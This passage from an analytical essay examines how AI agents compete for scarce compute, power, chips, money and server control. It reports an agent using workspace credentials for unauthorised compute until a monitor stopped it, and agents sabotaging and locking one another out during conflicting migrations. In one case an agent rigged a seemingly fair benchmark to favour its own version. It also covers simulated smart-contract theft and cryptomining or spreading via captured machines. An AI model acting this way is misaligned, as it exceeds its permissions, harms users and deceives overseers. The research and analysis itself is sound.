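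A separate monitoring agent reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run. By then the agent had made 15 successful requests, which used about 102,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and would have cost $0.06 at list prices. The amount is small partly because the researchers stepped in early, so it isn't a good guide to how much the agent would have taken. The episode also doesn't show that the agent would break into somebody else's account, since these credentials were already in its workspace. But its balance checks make it less likely that it used them by accident.

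An agent can use captured compute to acquire more. One way is to mine cryptocurrency, which, unlike chip-hours, can be saved and later spent on renting chips. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* calls cryptocurrency "a pathway into the economy" for agents. At the Pearl miner's rate of return, though, mining adds little compute. Coins from 9,600 stolen card-hours would rent about 1,600 more, and mining on those would pay for about 270, so all the later rounds together would add only a fifth to the original 9,600. Using the stolen hours to break into other machines could be far more effective. The total keeps growing if each captured machine leads on average to more than one new capture before its owner evicts the intruder; below that rate, the spread dies out. Trend Micro notes that attackers can easily swap a miner for malware that spreads.

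### Losing compute to a queue

Agents can also waste computing capacity without anybody stealing it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

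Each agent can have a sensible reason to do this. If the next free place goes to whoever asks next, an agent that asks more often gets more places. But handling requests also takes capacity. Suppose the system could run C jobs if it had no requests to handle, and each request uses up as much capacity as a fraction a of a job. If n agents send F requests in total, there is room for C − aF jobs. An agent that sends f of those requests gets

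f/F × (C − aF) = Cf/F − af

jobs. This has the same form as a contest for a fixed prize, with requests in place of arms, so by Corchón's formula handling them takes (n − 1)/n of the capacity. With ten agents and room for 1,000 jobs, only 100 get through, ten for each agent. If the agents simply took turns, with almost no requests, each could run nearly 100.

At 30 requests a second, one background program sends 108,000 an hour, so 22 of them could produce 2.4 million in about an hour. The flood could have come about this way, but Anthropic's figures aren't enough to confirm it. Its post doesn't give the number of agents, the length of the run or the number of jobs the system could have accepted, so we don't know what share of the capacity was lost. The agents may not have calculated anything, either. Anthropic discusses the experiment as an example of agents built on similar models making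 similar choices, so a bad decision by one is likely to be made by many.

The post also describes agents that locked one another out of a server because their owners had ordered conflicting code migrations. The queue, however, clogged without any agent needing to take control of it, so there was no controlling agent to evict. A monitor that measured only how busy the system was might have shown it working at full capacity, since useless requests keep a machine as busy as useful ones. The utilisation figure in the formula for d therefore has to count only useful work.

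Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. An operator could instead limit how often each owner's agents, taken together, may ask for computing time. If the limit applied to each agent separately, an owner could get around it by starting more copies.

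## Electricity, chips and data-centre sites

An agent that hacks into somebody else's chips can use them only until the owner shuts it out. To keep computing indefinitely, it would need chips that nobody else could switch off, electricity to run them and a building with enough cooling. All of these are strongly rival, meaning that one agent's use of them largely prevents another's.

Power stations have to generate roughly what users draw at each moment, apart from what batteries can absorb or supply. At night, when plants have spare capacity, supplying one more user costs little beyond the fuel. On a hot afternoon when every plant is running at full capacity, any power one user draws is unavailable to others. Chips are a simpler case, because each one can be in only one place at a time. Users compete for sites mainly because of their grid connections. A line that carries 500 megawatts can't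 serve two campuses that each need 400, and a new line can take years.

Electricity, chips and data-centre sites are each worth much less without the others. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $0.14 an hour. If somebody diverts that electricity, the owner loses $2 of computing an hour. A thief who steals chips but has no powered site to run them in can only sell them.

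### What software could take by itself

An agent would need people or robots to carry a chip out of a building, and somewhere to put it afterwards. Even if it took over every computer on a site, the owner could still cut the power by hand. But an agent may be able to influence who gets electricity, chips and sites, or stop others from using them, without possessing them.

| Prize | What possession takes | How software could influence who gets it | How software could deny it to others |
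|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Wires, and machines that draw the power | Bid for supply, or alter instructions to power stations | Open a circuit breaker through its controls |
| Chips | Somebody to carry them and somewhere to run them | Order them before others do | Shut down the cooling |
| Site | A legal owner and people on the spot | Apply for permits and grid connections | Disable the cooling or the door locks |

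An AI agent's influence can determine who gets a lot of hardware. If a purchasing agent orders the last 1,000 chips a manufacturer has this year, competitors of the agent's owner go without. But the manufacturer still has to deliver the chips, and the owner can cancel the order. Similarly, an agent that schedules *dispatch*, the decision about which power stations run and how much they produce, could favour one customer until a human operator overrules it.

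Denying others the use of equipment needs less cooperation from people than taking possession of it. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* quotes Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, who thinks an attacker could shut down a data centre's computers by compromising systems such as cooling, fire suppression and access control. João's *The Internet Brief #1* describes a similar cyberattack that forced refrigeration into defrost at hundreds of French supermarkets on the night of 11 October 2026. A scan five days earlier had found 1,331 refrigeration control pages in France that anyone on the internet could reach, though nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in.

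### The queue for power in Texas

At the end of 2024, large new customers were asking the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for 63 gigawatts (GW) of power. By June 2026 they were asking for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for a venture capital firm. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW.

Much of this demand is probably not real. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the chair of Texas's utility commission as saying "a lot of that load will not actually come here." McEntush explains that developers routinely apply for several sites at once, often before they have a customer.

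A developer can improve its odds by applying for more sites than it needs. If each application has an independent one-in-four chance of success, a developer that needs one site and applies for four has a 68% chance of getting at least one. But if every developer does the same, the queue becomes four times as long while the amount of power available stays the same, so each application's chances fall. The agents that requested a place in a job queue 30 times a second were in the same sort of race.

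A Texas law passed in 2025 makes applications to connect to the grid more expensive. Applicants must prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also accept being cut off in an emergency. Software could write thousands of applications in a day, but each would need proof that the applicant controls a site.

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. No project was to move forward until the audit was finished (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT then delayed a major review of pending requests (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits.

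That part of the pause ended on 16 November, and one of the first permits afterwards apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. However, FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that ERCOT has not published its findings and that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate moratorium.

Residents are also contesting data-centre sites. In June San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt a data-centre moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reported in May that legislators in at least 14 states were considering moratoriums, and that county commissioners in Utah had received death threats over a proposed project.

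Some firms have tried to avoid the queue by building next to a power station, but nobody else can use the electricity they consume. McEntush describes a 760 MW campus in Freestone, Texas, that takes much of a neighbouring gas plant's output. The state agreed on condition that the campus can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT.

These disputes are between firms, governments and residents, not AI agents. They are evidence of how scarce power and sites have become and how many people's opposition an agent would have to overcome, but not of how agents would behave.

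### The largest sites

The biggest AI data centre in operation as of November 2026 is probably the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 MW, counting only the computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

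The order is uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. The Abilene figure appears to include two buildings that, according to Kern, Oracle has not confirmed are running. Epoch AI also measures how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses.

Chips are becoming more concentrated in large data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A small number of sites therefore matter more to an agent or government that wants to control a lot of compute or deny it to someone else.

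### Too many agents for the capacity

AI agents can overload a shared supply even when none of them wants to take anything from the others. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with seven agents running small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, every agent either tried to use a resource or held back. The resource had room for C agents, with C between 1 and 6. The agents didn't know C and saw only how many had tried in recent rounds.

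If no more than C agents tried to use the resource, those who tried scored a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the resource was overloaded, so those who tried lost a point and the others scored one. Johnson measured overload as the share of rounds in which more than C agents tried.

He compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent tossed a weighted coin. In the others, agents had different models, learned by adjusting how far they followed or went against their model's forecast of demand, or did both. In the most sophisticated population, a mechanism also sorted agents with similar habits into groups.

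The coin-tossers caused the least overload when the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, but with more room, the varied agents that could learn did best and hardly ever overloaded it. The crossover was also near one half with 11 and 15 agents.

Grouping reduced overload when capacity was very scarce. With room for two of the seven agents, it cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points, because the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither, so fewer tried to use the capacity at the same time. When capacity was plentiful, grouping made overload slightly worse. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical cheap software, while the same cars with five chargers would benefit from varied models that learn.

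The coin-tossers had a considerable advantage because each tried with probability C/7, which built in the correct ratio. The result may therefore reflect the value of knowing the capacity more than the drawbacks of intelligence. With room for one agent, this rule overloads the resource in about 26% of rounds (from the binomial formula), against 91.5% for the most sophisticated population. With room for five, it still causes overload in 36% of rounds, because five agents try on average and the number often goes above that. The grouped agents avoided overload partly because only three or four tried on average, which left places empty. The overload measure doesn't count this unused capacity as a loss.

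Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents in the grouped population that followed their model's forecast won 84% of the time. But the resource was overloaded in more than nine rounds out of ten, and in those rounds the points went to agents that had stayed away. The agents that followed the forecast therefore won mostly by avoiding the crowd, and very seldom got the resource.

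In related work that Johnson cites, larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than smaller ones in the same game. None of the agents could bargain, pay for a place or attack a competitor, so the experiment is about crowding. Its most useful lesson for an operator is to work out the ratio of capacity to agents before switching the agents on.

### When fighting destroys the prize

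A fight over a building can damage the building. Suppose two agents contest a site worth V, and fighting destroys a fraction f of it whoever wins. They are then competing for (1 − f)V, and with the ratio form and m = 1 they spend half of that between them. The total loss is

fV + (1 − f)V/2 = (1 + f)V/2.

If the fight destroys none of the prize (f = 0), the total loss is the usual 0.5V. If it destroys 40% of the prize (f = 0.4), the agents spend only 0.3V on fighting because they expect less to win, but the 0.4V destroyed raises the total loss to 0.7V.

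An attacker may also want to destroy a site to slow down a competitor. Suppose the site is worth V to its holder, and destroying it is worth only 0.1V to the attacker. If a unit of effort counts equally on both sides, the contest formulas with d = 1 and t = 0.1 give the attacker a 9% chance of success. But attacking a large, fixed building may take much less effort than defending it. If each unit of attack counts as much as ten units of defence, the attacker succeeds half the time. It spends 0.025V, the holder spends 0.25V, and together they end up 0.725V worse off on average. The Week's *Data centers* quotes a comment that a drone costing less than a new car can cripple infrastructure worth billions.

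Several governments attacked data centres in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in September. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. Mint's *Decoded* reports that these housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips.

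After two of the Yandex sites went offline, the share of the company's cloud addresses that answered João's checks fell to about 30% of normal. This measures lost service, not how many chips burned. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* relays a Politico report in which an analyst explains that any destroyed chips will be hard to replace, because Russia has to import most such equipment under sanctions and global demand is high.

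### Files that outlive their buildings

In September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. The strikes therefore caused permanent data loss only where no copy existed elsewhere.

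Copies of data have to be far enough apart that a single event doesn't destroy them all. AWS spreads data across several zones in a region so that it survives the loss of one, but the damage in Bahrain reached more than one zone. According to DW, a 2021 fire in Strasbourg permanently destroyed some customers' data because their backups were in the same building.

Protecting a service costs more than protecting a file. If the machines at a site are worth 80 and the data 20, a backup on a distant disk reduces the loss in a direct hit from 100 to 80. To keep the service running, the operator also needs spare machines. The Ukrainian company MiroHost had reserved some in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that only about one customer in 20 suffered when a Russian attack destroyed the company's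 Kyiv data centre on 23 September.

Such precautions also affect whether a threat of sabotage deters an attack. Suppose a government would gain 10 from attacking but expects a 30% chance of losing a data centre worth 100 in retaliation. The expected loss of 30 outweighs the gain. If the government has enough spare capacity abroad to limit the damage to 5, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and the threat no longer deters it. An agent that could move its files to rented machines elsewhere might have even less to lose, so a threat to bomb its data centre would put more pressure on the building's owner than on the agent.

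A senior official told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that they could respond in kind. This is some evidence of the motive, but not of whether Russia became more cautious. Joseph Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI told Politico that such attacks probably violate international humanitarian law and are a major risk to populations that depend on digital services. Kubo Macak, a specialist in that law, explained that a data centre counts as a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it would bring a concrete military advantage. That is hard to judge from outside, because the same building may serve both an army and civilian services such as a food-delivery app.

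## Digital things only one agent can hold: money and control of a system

A company can restore its files from backups after a fire, but it can't recover stolen money by restoring last week's account balance. Although the balance is only a number, it is rival because the people who accept the money follow common rules about which payments count.

### One balance and several copies of the key

If a digital coin were just a file, its owner could give the same coin to two shops. A bank prevents this by keeping the only official record of balances, subtracting each payment and refusing any that the payer's balance doesn't cover. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* proposed a way to do this without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record of payments in chronological order, and nobody can change an old entry without redoing the computing work behind it. An owner pays by signing with a secret key.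 If the owner signs the same coins over to two people, only the earlier payment counts.

Thousands of computers store the whole Bitcoin record, and storing it doesn't give their owners any bitcoin. The private key needed to spend a balance can also be copied. But two agents with the same key share one balance, and once one of them spends it, the other can't.

Stealing money by copying a key therefore takes two steps, copying the key and then spending the money. After the first step, the holder has lost nothing and can still move the money to a new key, which makes the thief's copy useless. If the thief spends the money first, the holder loses all of it and d = 1.

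The ratio form suits this race well. Suppose the thief needs 1/x hours on average to make its payment, the holder needs 1/y hours on average to move the money to safety, and each one's chance of finishing in the next moment stays the same however long it has been trying. The thief then finishes first with probability x/(x + y), where the speeds x and y take the place of arms. If the thief needs one minute on average and the holder needs a day to notice and react, the thief wins 1,440 times out of 1,441, so nearly all of the holder's defence has to come before anyone copies the key.

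A second thief with the same key and the same speed would halve the first thief's chances of getting what the key unlocks. A thief therefore has good reason to hide a stolen key from other thieves, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face could share what they learned about the scorer without losing anything.

If both payments go out at almost the same time, the network's rules determine which one succeeds. BSV Blockchain's *First Seen Rule for Transaction Validity*, which documents an offshoot of Bitcoin, describes a race to reach the computers that hold most of the network's processing power. On Bitcoin itself, many computers let a later payment replace an unconfirmed one if it offers a higher processing fee. Two agents with the same key could then keep raising their fees until nearly the whole balance went to whoever processed the winning payment.

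### Payments that someone can undo

A bank can freeze an account while it investigates a theft, and it can often reverse a transfer if the money is still in the banking system. A cryptocurrency payment is usually final, because nobody has the authority to undo it and rewriting the record would take too much computing. But some companies that issue dollar-backed coins can freeze particular balances, and an exchange can freeze stolen coins that a thief deposits there. Stopping or reversing a theft therefore depends on whether somebody controls the ledger, or at least the place where the thief wants to cash out.

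Suppose a bank reverses a theft of V with probability r. The thief expects to gain (1 − r)V and the holder expects to lose the same amount, so each spends (1 − r)V/4 on the contest. With r = 0.6, each side spends 0.1V instead of 0.25V. The chance of a reversal therefore reduces effort on both sides, even when the bank never gets the money back.

However, the power to reverse payments can be abused. An agent that buys a file and then falsely reports the payment as fraud may get its money back and keep the file. This gives sellers of copyable goods a special reason to prefer payments that can't be reversed, since the seller of a rival good can at least demand its return.

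### Agents that empty smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger like Bitcoin's) that holds money and pays it out according to its code, without a person approving each payment. If the code has a flaw, someone who finds it may be able to take other users' money. Researchers can test whether AI agents can do this on a simulated copy of a blockchain, and measure how many dollars' worth they take without touching real funds.

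Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw in a contract and profit from it. Ten models had up to eight attempts per contract. Together they succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

Some models may have read about these thefts in their training data, so the team also looked separately at thefts that happened after that data was collected. On those, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of 34 contracts for at most $4.6 million. That is less than 1% of the first sum, but the success rate was slightly higher (56% against 51%). The later set has far fewer contracts, and they held less money.

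The team then tried Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, making one attempt at each. Both models found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so a thief would have made $218 before labor costs.

Other people found the same two flaws. Four days after the agents discovered one of them, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. In the other case, an anonymous rescuer withdrew all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The rescuer had to take the money before a thief did, because there was no other way to save it.

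A few months earlier, in an independent academic study titled *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) built an agent called A1 and tested it on 36 past thefts with six models. Each model tried each case twice, for a total of 432 runs, and could test up to five versions of its attack per run. A1 succeeded on 26 of the 36 cases and took $9.33 million in simulation. The average run cost between $0.03 with the cheapest models and $3.59 with OpenAI's o3-pro, and all the runs cost about $335 in total.

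One contract accounts for $8.59 million of A1's takings, or 92%. Without it, the total is about $0.74 million. The models may have remembered that case. To test this, Gervais and Zhou removed all the functions from several contracts, which left no flaw to find, and asked the models again. Only o3-pro and o3 had exploited the $8.59 million contract, and both confidently named its flaw even with the functions removed. A1's successes on thefts that happened after its models' training data ended are better evidence of skill, but there are only a few of them.

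Later tests produced larger sums. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the Anthropic benchmark with 12 thefts reported since January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, produced successful exploits in all 12 cases, for a total of $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model.

| Test | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated takings |
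|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, all past thefts | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, thefts after training data ended | 34 | 19 | Up to $4.6 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |
| Gervais and Zhou, past thefts | 36 | 26 | $9.33 million |
| Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview only | 12 | 12 | $35 million |

Dollar totals are an unreliable measure of progress. Xiao and colleagues estimated that takings doubled every 1.3 months over a year, and Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for newer models. But two flaws make up 92% of the value in the earlier set of 34 contracts, so one extra success can greatly change a model's total. The amount a thief could take depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time, and hardly at all on how complicated the code was.

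Success rates, which are less sensitive to a few rich contracts, have also risen. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 71.0% of the tasks that involved draining funds, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. These tests ran on a clean private blockchain and sometimes used stand-ins for real contracts. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data set and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

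### When several searchers want the same money

In these simulations no rival was trying to reach the money first. Gervais and Zhou add one in a simple model. Each scan of a contract costs c, a fraction ρ of contracts have an exploitable flaw, and a flawed contract holds V. An attacker and a defender with the same tools each find the flaw first half the time, so the attacker's expected profit per scan is

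ρV/2 − c.

The attacker breaks even at V = 2c/ρ, which is $6,000 when c = $3 and one contract in a thousand is flawed. The defender in this model is a researcher who gets 10% of V as a reward for reporting the flaw, and so breaks even only when V is $60,000. Gervais and Zhou worry that attackers will be able to pay for far more scanning than defenders.

That gap comes from the reward, but a contract's owner has all of V at stake, so an owner who scans in the same race breaks even at $6,000, like the attacker. An owner who scans the contract before putting money into it doesn't have to race, and breaks even at $3,000. The model is more worrying for contracts whose owners have lost interest or can't be reached, as was the case with one of the two flaws the Anthropic project discovered.

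We can apply the same model to that project's figures. GPT-5 cost $1,738 for each flaw it found, and the flaws were worth $1,847 on average, so a lone thief would clear $109 per flaw. If a second thief scanned the same contracts equally well, each would expect half the takings and lose about $815 per flaw.

Cheaper searching would let more thieves cover their costs but wouldn't increase the amount of money available to steal. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack had fallen by roughly two thirds over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of searching fell as much, to about $580 per flaw, three equally good thieves could cover their costs, but adding a fourth would make all of them lose money. The three would together spend about 94% of what they took, which is close to the share spent in the fixed-prize contest when there are many contestants.

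Past races were often slow. Gervais and Zhou could measure how long the flaw had been open before the theft in about half of their cases, and in half of those it was more than 24 days. A week's delay in detection cuts o3-pro's chance of success from 46.5% to 21.0%, counting both whether it would find a working attack and whether it would finish in time. Their summary gives a larger drop, from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week, because the first range counts only whether an agent would finish in time. Races against other fast agents would probably leave less time than these past races did.

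### One live server, one set of permissions

Control of a computer system can be rival for the same reason as money. Developers can store a hundred versions of a program, but only one can be live if the operator has set up the server to run one version for its users. An internet address leads to whatever its owner has connected to it, and a name in a code repository points to one line of work at a time. In an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code, though they weren't trying to take anything from one another.

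Two agents can share administrator permissions on a server without conflict. But an administrator can usually remove other administrators, so shared access lasts only while neither uses that power. If they come into conflict, the first to remove the other gets sole control. Two agents holding the same key to a balance are in a similar position, but on a server a higher authority, such as the machine's owner, can usually reverse the removal.

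The people who run a system also decide how scarce control of it is. An operator could run three versions of a program side by side and send a third of the users to each. This takes more hardware and may cause trouble if the versions store data differently, but it is physically possible.

### Three migrations and one backend

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on this kind of conflict, inspired by something it had seen in real use. It gave three instances of the same Claude model a virtual machine each. A fourth machine ran a Python backend (the part of a service that works behind the scenes). All three agents had orders to migrate the backend to a new programming language, but each was assigned a different one. Initially none of them knew about the others. The agents had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

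Every model tested soon interpreted the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The agents cut off one another's access, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own. The sabotage became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by how they ended. A conflict ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and in a *truce* if all three agreed on how to end it, which could simply mean that they all stood down. The fourth group was conflicts that never settled.

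With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most episodes settled within two hours.

The 98% figure counts how episodes ended, so it may leave out a good deal of fighting. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid the lockout and made peace. Anthropic says that more capable models can also take forceful action faster. The four categories don't measure how long the service was down or how much damage the agents did before the truce, both of which an operator would want to know.

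Some agents considered the harm they might cause. One based on Mythos Preview thought about taking away its rivals' access and noted that this might hurt real colleagues, but it also worried that an endless fight would make the service unusable. In many of the episodes that ended peacefully, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem fair but favour Rust. Its version won, and the other two agents gave up their migrations.

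Those two agents behaved well toward their rival, but their own users didn't get what they had asked for. There were three different orders for one backend, so at most one user could get what they wanted.

Each agent could have kept its own version of the code. A finished Rust version on one machine takes nothing away from a Go version on another, so d was 0 for the code. But the agents couldn't share the live backend, because installing one version meant removing another.

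It is easy to see why such a fight escalates. Suppose each agent replaces the live program with its own version at random moments, and agent 1 does so r₁ times an hour. It then holds the backend for

r₁ / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

of the time. With equal rates, each agent holds it a third of the time. An agent that doubles its rate gets half, but if all three do so, they are back at a third each and the service is interrupted twice as often. Locking the others out beats any rate of replacement, because the winner then keeps the backend for as long as the lock holds. An operator can remove that temptation by giving no agent the right to revoke another's access. The agents could still go on replacing one another's versions unless someone also decides who may change the live program.

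### Was it scarcity or the orders?

Another reading of the experiment is that the orders caused the fight and scarcity had little to do with it. Anthropic presents it under the heading of incompatible goals. Anderson also describes it as a case of conflicting goals, and suggests that overeager agents may turn small mistakes in their instructions into conflicts. On this view, three agents with the same order would have shared the one backend without much trouble.

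That may well be true, but the orders were incompatible only because there was one backend. "Translate this program into Rust" and "translate this program into Go" don't conflict if each agent has its own copy to put into service. So the fight may have needed both the different orders and the single live slot. An experiment could separate them by varying each in turn:

| | One live backend | A live backend for each agent |
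|---|---|---|
| Different languages | The experiment as it was run | If the sabotage stops here, the single slot was necessary |
| Same language | If the sabotage stops here, the different orders were necessary | Baseline |

The agents with separate backends would still need to be able to reach one another's machines, because otherwise a lack of sabotage might only mean that they had no opportunity. With 120 episodes in each condition, the experimenters could usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

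Another Anthropic experiment provides some evidence about agents that share a slot without having opposed orders. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game in a shared repository, with a forum where they could talk. Their proposed changes competed for a place in the one common version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 sets of changes and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few were accepted, often because they clashed with other changes and the agents then abandoned them. This wasted a lot of work, but there is no report of the agents sabotaging one another, even though the same two models had some of the worst results in the migration experiment. Agents in the crowded job queue also got in each other's way without attacking anyone.

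This supports the view that a scarce slot alone isn't enough to start a fight. The comparison is loose, though, because the game builders were told to work together and the migrating agents were not. Anthropic describes no experiment for the top right cell of the table, where agents have different orders but don't share a slot. There would probably be little fighting there, since an agent could finish its task without touching anyone else's machine.

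A third possible cause is that the agents misunderstood what was happening. They began without knowing about one another, and mistook the interference for hostility when it came from the other agents' orders. Many of the truces came after an agent realised this. To test this explanation, the experimenters could keep the three languages and the single backend, but tell each agent at the start that two colleagues have different orders. If most of the sabotage disappeared, an operator could prevent similar fights by adding a sentence to the instructions, without paying for a second server.

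## Why copied models still need scarce hardware

A file of model weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips and powers them. Each *instance*, or running copy of the model, occupies its chips for as long as it runs. Economists call two things *complements* when having one makes the other more valuable. Weights and chips are an extreme case because neither is much use to an AI company without the other. An agent that steals weights therefore has a new reason to want hardware.

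### How many chips an instance takes

The weights of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (parts that handle different kinds of input) for each token, but all of them have to stay in memory because different tokens need different experts. AMD (2026) ran one instance on 8 of its MI355X chips. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3* (2026), also gives 8 as the minimum on recent chips, but recommends 16 on the older H200, which has less memory. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists 8 chips for the smallest installation of another large open model.

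If each instance needs 8 chips, a holder with 8,000 chips can run 1,000 instances and a thief with 80 can run 10. The thief can make a hundred more copies of the model file, but it can still run only 10 instances.

A copied model may be unusable on hardware with slightly too little memory. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, eight B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short of the memory needed to load Kimi K3, a gap of less than 2% of the file's size. A thief with only those chips could store the weights less precisely to make them fit, but the model might then perform worse.

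An instance can work on several requests at once, so there can be more agents at work than instances. In a user's report on Moonshot AI's model page, Kimi K3 running on 16 H200s produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request and about 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests, or 2.7 for each. More agents can share an instance if each works more slowly.

It is hard to say how much work a given number of chips can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* discusses one method, which divides OpenAI's computing capacity by that of a human brain and gets about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own estimate is around 500 times larger. Both estimates start from the available compute, because the number of stored copies of the model doesn't affect the answer.

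If a model's value is proportional to how many instances an agent can run, the thief with 80 chips gains at most 1% of what the holder has, so t = 0.01. Real gaps can be wider. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Spheron calculates that Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s. If OpenAI used all its capacity to run a model of that size, it could run roughly 53,000 instances, while a thief with 80 H100s could run two.

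However, a stolen model's value to a thief isn't always proportional to the hardware the thief has. A thief that wants the model to find one software flaw may need to run only a few instances, and a government may already have plenty of chips. A thief can also publish the weights so that others can run them, in which case the thief's own lack of hardware does little to protect the model's original holder.

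A thief could also rent the chips. Spheron offered eight B300s, enough for one Kimi K3 instance, for $53.92 an hour on 12 November 2026. At that price, ten instances would cost about $13,000 a day and a thousand would cost about $1.3 million a day, far more than copying the file a thousand times.

### Is the economic good the idea or the copy?

Economists disagree about whether ideas are really copyable goods, and each side's argument applies to a different part of an AI system. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and builds a factory that makes 100,000 of them a year. To make twice as many, the firm needs a second factory and more workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had spent 20,000 hours on design, it could have made 30-megabyte drives in the same factory. With the better design and two factories,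 it would produce three times as much storage as it originally did.

Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for ideas and X for rival inputs such as machines and labour. Then

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

Doubling the rival inputs (λ = 2) doubles output without any new ideas, so doubling the ideas as well more than doubles output. The better design also makes a factory more valuable, because the factory now produces 50% more storage. A better model likewise makes chips more valuable.

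Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, argue that ideas have economic value only when they are embodied in people, machines or goods, which are rival. In their software example, copying a program takes time, storing it takes memory, and while one person is using a particular copy, others can't use it.

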